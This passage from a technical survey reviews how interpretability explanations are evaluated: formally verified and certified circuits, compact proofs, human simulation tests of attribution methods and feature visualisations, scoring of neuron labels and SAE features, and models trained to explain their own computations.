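The same tools can prove claims about a network's components. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for circuits whose outputs stay within a tolerance δ of the full network's for every input in a continuous region. They set the removed components to fixed values, join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and use a verifier to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than δ. A greedy loop removes components as long as the proof succeeds.

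They compared this with the usual practice of checking sample inputs. The components were single units for the digits and convolutional filters for the other tasks. The fourth task, TaxiNet, uses camera images from a taxiing aircraft.

| Task | Components, by sampling | Components, by proof | Sampled circuits that match throughout the region | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 2,971 s |
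| Digits | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 180 s |

Most circuits that passed on the samples failed on some nearby input, and fixing them took only one to three more components on average. Proof is slower than sampling, which took less than half a second per circuit.

Setting the removed components to zero is still an arbitrary choice, so Hadad and colleagues also prove that the circuit's output on given reference inputs stays within the tolerance for all values the removed components could take on inputs in the region. Circuits found by setting removed components to zero or to average values had this property in only 33% to 63% of cases.

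Minimal circuits are harder to guarantee than minimal sets of input features, because adding a component can break a circuit that works. Suppose three components output x2, x1 and x1, and the network combines them with "exclusive or". The two copies of x1 cancel, so the output is x2. Removing one copy breaks the circuit but removing both does not, so a loop that tries single removals may stop with three components when one is enough. Hadad and colleagues prove that this problem disappears if the circuit must have both properties, the removed components' values come from a region at least as large as the inputs', and any mixture of activations from that region could occur. Image networks probably don't meet the last condition exactly, since combining half the activations from one picture with half from another rarely gives the activations of any third picture.

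### Circuits that survive changes to the data

A circuit can also depend too much on the examples used to find it. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this by running any existing discovery method 1,000 times, each time on a random part of the data. In their image experiments they delete each example with probability p = 0.6. A component joins the final circuit only if it appears in more than a share τ = 0.95 of runs, after allowing for sampling error. The number of examples that anyone could then add, delete or replace without affecting this decision is

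r = log(1.5 − τ)/log p, rounded down

For these settings the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single change. Covering five changes with the same τ would require deleting about 89% of the examples in each run.

The formula works because changing an example does not affect the 60% of runs that leave it out. A component's share of runs can therefore fall by at most 0.4, from just above 0.95 to just above 0.55. This guarantees that most runs still include the component, but it does not prove the paper's stronger theorem that the certified decision stays the same. For example, suppose a discovery method always includes a component unless one particular picture is in the data. If that picture replaces another, the component's share drops from 100% to 60%, and the procedure no longer certifies it.

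On ImageNet photographs, certified circuits for the ResNet-101 network kept 34% of the channels and correctly identified images of their own class 95% of the time. Ordinary circuits kept 70% of the channels and were correct 83% of the time. For the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 Small, certified circuits used 13% of the connections and ordinary circuits used 30%, both with perfect accuracy. The repeated runs share much of their computation, so the procedure takes only about 2.4 times as long as the original method.

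The accuracy figures are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they look. Anani and colleagues test each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that output "crocodile" for every picture would score 100%. On one set of difficult photographs, the circuits scored 94% and the full network scored 7%, but a faithful explanation of that network would have to reproduce its mistakes. Stability doesn't show faithfulness either, since a method that always returned the same arbitrary circuit would be perfectly stable. The certificate does rule out that a component was included because of one unusual example, and it can do so for much larger networks than Hadad and colleagues' verifier can handle.

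### Shorter proofs from better understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an explanation to shorten a proof, rather than using a proof to support an explanation as the methods above do. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and the networks were correct 99.92% of the time on average. The researchers wanted to prove a minimum accuracy over all 16.8 million possible sequences.

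Running a network on every sequence gives its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works, but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. By examining the weights, Gross and colleagues found that the networks attend more to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, and copy whatever they attend to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Using these findings, the researchers proved that a network is right on a sequence if it is right on simpler versions containing at most three different numbers, which leaves far fewer cases to check.

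| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the details of attention and copying | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same without separating averages from small variations | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Each proof assumes that whatever the explanation leaves out takes the most harmful values possible. The result is therefore valid even if the explanation is wrong, though the proof will then usually guarantee very little. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends grading any explanation of a network's mechanism by how short a proof it allows and how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy.

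The experiments give some support to this. One group of proofs treats attention as depending only on the size of the number attended to. For proofs of the same length, the guaranteed accuracy was higher when the network's attention came closer to depending only on size. In the group with the clearest trend, this relationship explained 41% of the variation.

A weak guarantee, however, doesn't show that an explanation is bad. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the actual errors were small. But the proof had to allow for the worst case of how those errors could combine, which was orders of magnitude larger, so it guaranteed almost nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short reason why such errors stay small. Their networks had only one layer, and if they are right, the problem will probably get worse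 with more. They suggest estimating how errors typically combine instead, although the result would no longer be a proof.

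## Whether a reader of the explanation can predict the network

Most explanations are for people, and someone who understands a network should be able to predict what it will do on inputs they haven't seen. A simulation test measures how much an explanation helps a reader do this. The tester gives a reader the explanation, asks what the network will output for new inputs, and compares the reader's accuracy with that of a reader without it. The reader can be a person, another model, or a program that applies the explanation as a set of rules.

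In the example network, a reader who knows only that x1 and x2 each scored 0.5 at (1, 1) will probably predict an output of 0.5 at (1, 0), but the output there is still 1. A reader with the explanation "Add the inputs and cap the total at 1" would correctly predict 1.

### What the test has to control for

Hase and Bansal (2020) used two versions of the test in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In forward simulation, people study some examples and then predict the model's output for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation of it, then predict the model's output when the input is changed.

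Both versions need a baseline in which people see the same examples without explanations, since people learn something about a model from examples alone. A forward test also has to use different inputs from the ones explained. LIME's explanations, for instance, include the model's predicted output, so anyone who sees the explanation of a test input can read the answer there.

Readers may also predict the network's output from their own knowledge of the task. One of Hase and Bansal's models classified film reviews as positive or negative with 81% accuracy. A person who ignored the model and labelled ordinary reviews correctly would therefore predict its output correctly 81% of the time. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of inputs that the model got right and wrong, so that giving the true label would succeed only half the time. They also made people answer every question, because otherwise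 an explanation that covered only the easy cases could score well.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) added a placebo heat map that shows which parts of an image stand out visually but contains no information about the model. They also assigned different people to each condition, because people who take the same test twice may improve through practice.

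### Attributions as a guide to the model's answers

Hase and Bansal tested 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of the film-review model and of a second model that used personal records to estimate whether someone earned over $50,000 a year. Without explanations, they were right about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on incomes. LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on incomes, with a margin of error of about 9, but by only 1 point on reviews. None of the other four methods clearly helped on either task when the researchers combined the forward and counterfactual tests.

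Even the result for LIME is fairly weak evidence. It is the only significant result among ten comparisons, and its p-value of 0.014 would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Practice may also explain part of the gain, because the same students answered the same questions before and after seeing explanations, and no control group repeated the test without explanations.

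The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. These ratings did not predict whether the students then answered correctly. On reviews, a rating one point higher on the seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points.

A correct explanation may not help a reader predict the network's output. In one case, a model judged a review positive, and a method called Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition for that judgment. The altered review had "teary" instead of "bittersweet", so the condition no longer applied and readers couldn't use the explanation to predict the new output, which was negative. To predict the effect of changing a feature, readers need to know whether the feature was necessary as well as whether it was sufficient.

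Colin and colleagues ran a larger study of three image classifiers, with 1,150 people recruited online. Participants saw images with a classifier's answers and heat maps, then predicted its answers on new images without heat maps. The table gives their average accuracy over three sessions on tasks with two possible answers.

| Explanation during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet, half misclassified |
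|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Placebo | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

The husky classifier had learned to use the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. Grad-CAM heat maps made this easy to notice and raised people's accuracy in predicting the classifier's output by about 20 points. Heat maps also helped people predict how a model sorted leaves, a task that is hard for non-experts. On the ImageNet photographs, no method gave a useful improvement. A heat map shows which part of an image influenced the model's output, which is enough if the rule is "snow means wolf", but it may not reveal what the model detected there or why it was wrong. Colin and colleagues found that none of the standard faithfulness scores predicted when a method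 would help people.

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, tested whether attributions help people choose the better of two models, rather than predict a model's outputs. They showed 796 people explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices in New York, one trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, and asked which would be more accurate.

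| Source of the feature scores | Correct, 19 features | Correct, 27 features, many of them empty |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers (placebo) | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

Comparing results with chance is not enough, because people given placebo explanations scored 60.2%. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people with useless explanations chose whichever model had the smaller error on the listing displayed, which would have been right in six of the ten cases. Measured against the placebo rather than chance, SHAP's advantage on those data is about 9 points instead of nearly 20. The ridge scores were accurate because they came directly from the weights of the model they explained, but people who used them did worse than people given random numbers.

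### Why good predictions can come from a bad explanation

A faithful explanation can fail a simulation test because it is too complicated for the reader to use, as a printout of all the weights would be. A poor result can therefore be due to the reader's limits, and a different reader might do better with the same explanation. Colin and colleagues point out that a simpler explanation is easier to apply but may mislead.

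*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) repeated Hase and Bansal's forward test with a trained model as the reader. With LIME explanations, the model was right 94% of the time after 16 training examples and 100% after 100, compared with 82% and 86% without explanations. Hase and Bansal's students reached about 82% with LIME. But the model received the explanation of each input it had to predict, and LIME's weights add up to an estimate of the output, so it may have learned little more than to add them up. Its higher accuracy therefore may not mean that LIME contains information that people fail to use.

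Conversely, an unfaithful explanation can let a reader predict the network well on familiar inputs. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "wolf" if it contains snow and "husky" otherwise, and that 95% of wolf photographs and 5% of husky photographs contain snow. A reader who was falsely told that the classifier recognises the animal's face would still predict its output correctly 95% of the time. Only photographs of wolves without snow or huskies with snow would expose the mistake, and a random sample would contain few of them.

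Questions about unusual inputs are not always enough to test whether an explanation describes the network's steps correctly. A reader using program B would predict the example network perfectly on every input and still be wrong about how it works. Testing the steps requires questions about changes inside the network.

### Pictures of what a unit responds to

A feature visualisation is an artificial image made by adjusting pixels until one unit in a network responds as strongly as possible. Supporters of the method argue that it isolates what causes the unit to respond, whereas a photograph of a dog's face leaves it unclear whether the unit responds to the eyes or the whole face.

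*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this claim on the image classifier InceptionV1. Participants saw nine reference images for a unit and two copies of a new photograph, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different part. They had to choose the copy that would activate the unit more. Each of five groups of 50 people saw a different kind of reference image.

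| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Feature visualisations | 67% |
| Photographs that activate the unit strongly | 67% |
| A mixture of both | 67% |
| Photographs blurred except for the key region | 66% |
| None | 60% |

The visualisations helped a little, but ordinary photographs helped just as much. People with no reference images scored 60% by guessing from the photograph alone. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have been right 63% of the time. The two lead researchers scored only slightly better than the public on the same test, 69% with visualisations and 73% with photographs, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores.

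Some units were much easier to predict than others, and people did better when the two squares had very different effects. The squares had a fixed size, so they could not always separate one detail from its surroundings. The study is good evidence against a large advantage for visualisations on this task, but altering the images more precisely might still reveal a smaller one.

### Written summaries of an agent

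SySLLM (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) summarises an agent's policy in words instead of a graph. It turns a record of the agent's behaviour into sentences about what the agent observed and did at each step, and a language model then uses these to summarise the agent's goals, habits and weaknesses. The language model never examines the agent's network, so anything it writes about the agent's reasons is a guess based on behaviour.

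*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) compared these summaries with HIGHLIGHTS, which shows video clips of important moments. The researchers recruited 200 people and analysed the answers of 192. The agents had to find a key and unlock a door in a small grid. One agent saw much of the grid, another saw only nearby squares, and a third acted at random.

After watching two minutes of an agent's behaviour, 192 people compared the two kinds of summary, and 75.5% preferred the text. They also rated it higher on every measure, including clarity and accuracy. One wrote that the summary explained why an agent sometimes seemed to turn random corners.

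In a separate task, people read a written summary or watched HIGHLIGHTS clips, then tried to pick the matching agent from three short videos. Both groups did better than guessing, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any of the three agents. The study may have been too small to detect moderate differences, since the odds of a correct answer in one group were between 0.58 and 1.39 times those in the other, depending on the agent. For the short-sighted agent, people who read the summary were significantly more confident, though not significantly more accurate.

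Neither task asked people to predict an agent's next action, and every group had a summary. The results show that people like the text and can recognise an agent from it, but recognising an agent that wanders aimlessly is much easier than predicting its next turn. They therefore don't show that the text helps people predict what an agent will do.

Admoni and colleagues also asked researchers who work with such agents to write their own summaries from videos. SySLLM covered 84% of the experts' points on average, and the experts accepted about 84% of its points. But these figures compare two interpretations that were both made from outside the agent. In a survival game, one agent chose every action at random, and SySLLM's summary of it mentioned "a lack of strategic adaptation and learning from past failures". This is a plausible description of the behaviour, but the agent had no strategy to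 adapt.

*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tests whether written explanations predict an agent's actions. The method groups the situations in which the agent took each action and describes them in phrases such as "speed is low and angle is high". A program then turns the text back into rules and compares the actions those rules predict with the agent's.

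On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the rules matched 73% of the agent's actions on average. When the rules controlled the cart, they earned only 17% of the highest reward recorded for that game. Errors add up quickly over a run. If each prediction is right 73% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of ten correct predictions in a row is 4%. On MountainCar, where a car rocks its way out of a valley, more detailed descriptions matched about 92% of actions, and the rules completed the task in some runs.

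Terra and colleagues measured how well the rules matched the actions on the same recorded steps they had used to write the explanations, so the rules might match fewer actions on new steps. Running the rules in the game is a better test because it creates situations that are not in the record.

### Scoring labels for units and features

Language models can write labels for the units, or neurons, inside a network, such as "years between 2000 and 2003". In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL. They scored each label with a simulation test, in which GPT-4 read the label and predicted how active the neuron would be on each word of some text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

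*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) showed that a wrong label can get a perfect score. The test used ten passages, five that activated the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The test reveals the error only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance that any of the five will is about 0.5%, so the test would almost always miss the error.

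Huang and colleagues tested labels on text chosen to expose mistakes. They took 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8, which put them in the top 0.6%. For each neuron, they collected sentences containing words that the label covered, and other sentences that activated the neuron. Only 64% of the words covered by a label activated its neuron, and the labels covered only half of the words that activated the neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" did not respond to "Thursday" in a test sentence.

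Among these neurons, the original scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the results of the stricter test, so a very high score doesn't guarantee that a label is accurate. This doesn't show that the scores are useless in general, because all 300 neurons had high scores and a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether neurons affect the model's output in the way their labels suggest. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, copying in their values from a run on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, copying the neurons with the best-scoring labels worked about as well as copying random ones. Choosing neurons by how closely their activity tracked the relevant words worked far better, so some neurons did carry the information, but the label scores did not identify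 them. They found no task in which changing a single neuron had the expected effect.

Vague wording makes labels harder to test. More than 30% of the OpenAI labels contain the phrase "related to". With a label like "mentions of pizza and related food items", readers can disagree about whether to expect a response to "mozzarella".

### Scoring a feature without a label

When a label scores badly, the feature may have no clear meaning, or the label may describe a clear feature poorly. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) separate these possibilities by testing features without labels. They show a reader five short passages, four that activate a feature and one "intruder" that does not, and ask which is the intruder. The reader should be able to identify it if the other four have something recognisable in common, even if that is hard to put into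 words.

They tried this on 105 features that sparse autoencoders had found in a small language model. People identified the intruder 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This rose to 78% when the passages came from the 10% that activated the feature most strongly. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. The participants were the researchers, so less experienced readers might do worse. Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older Anthropic model, gave the features similar scores, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

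Running a large language model on every feature takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also developed a score that needs less. A small model converts each passage into a list of numbers, and the score measures whether passages that activate the feature are closer to one another than to other passages. Its correlation with the human scores was 0.42, which rose to 0.78 after the researchers trained the small model on similar examples.

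The intruder test also showed that a feature's meaning can depend on how active it is. In one version, all five passages activated the feature, but one did so at a different strength. If a feature only marked the presence of one thing, the odd passage should be impossible to identify except by guessing. A language model found a weak example among four strong ones up to 51% of the time. A high average score may therefore hide that weak activity means something different from strong activity.

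Both scores concern what activates a feature, not its effect on the output. They may also be high for features that reflect only the text, since Heap and colleagues found that features from networks with random weights can be as easy to label as those from trained networks.

### Training a model to explain itself

Instead of asking one model to study another from outside, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained language models to answer questions about their own internals. They used existing methods to produce the correct answers for three tasks:

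- Feature labels: given a direction in the model's activations, describe the text that activates it.
- Patching: given a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", predict the output after part of the internal state comes from a run on "Rome is the capital of".
- Removing inputs: given a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: B", predict whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what.

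For each task, they trained a copy of the model in question and compared it with a different model given the same training. The table shows scores out of 100. Label scores measure similarity to published labels, as judged by a language model. Scores for the other two tasks are the percentage of answers that were completely correct.

| Task | Model explained | Trained copy of that model | Different model, also trained | Same model, untrained |
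|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature labels | Llama-3.1-8B | 76 | 70 (Qwen3-8B) | 40 |
| Patching | Qwen3-8B | 64 | 54 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 5 |
| Removing inputs | Qwen3-8B | 83 | 58 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 9 |

Training was necessary. Without it, Qwen3-8B predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, but the answer changed in about half. Copies also needed fewer examples. With 0.8% of the training features, the Llama copy reached 71% to 89% of its final scores on the four measures of label quality, while Qwen reached 24% to 66%.

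Li and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of "privileged access", meaning that a model can learn to explain its own computations better than other models can. "Own" applies only loosely, because training changes the copy while the model it explains stays the same. Closely related models also matched the published labels as well as the copy did. Llama-3-8B and a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions both scored 77.

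This suggests that label quality depends on how similar the two models' activations are. A direction from one Llama model means much the same in a close relative, but a different kind of model first has to learn a translation. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 64 when it learned the translation from scratch and 74 when the researchers trained the translation beforehand. At least some of the copy's advantage therefore comes from not needing a translation.

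An even simpler explanation for the copy's advantage at predicting a hint's effect may be that a copy of Qwen can work out how Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question itself. Llama would often give a different answer. The copy could therefore predict well without any information about how the hint affects the computation. This is another way a reader can rely on its own knowledge of the task, and balancing the cases doesn't remove it, because the copy's knowledge is nearly the same as Qwen's.

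The trained explainers also depend on the methods that produced their training answers. Li and colleagues also scored labels by how well they predict a feature's activity. The copy's labels scored 45, slightly higher than the 43 for the published labels it had learned from, which they attribute to errors in the published labels. But Huang and colleagues found this kind of test too lenient, and a label can pass it without describing how the feature affects the output. Li and colleagues recommend using such explanations for quick access to a model's internals and checking them by direct experiment when the stakes are high.
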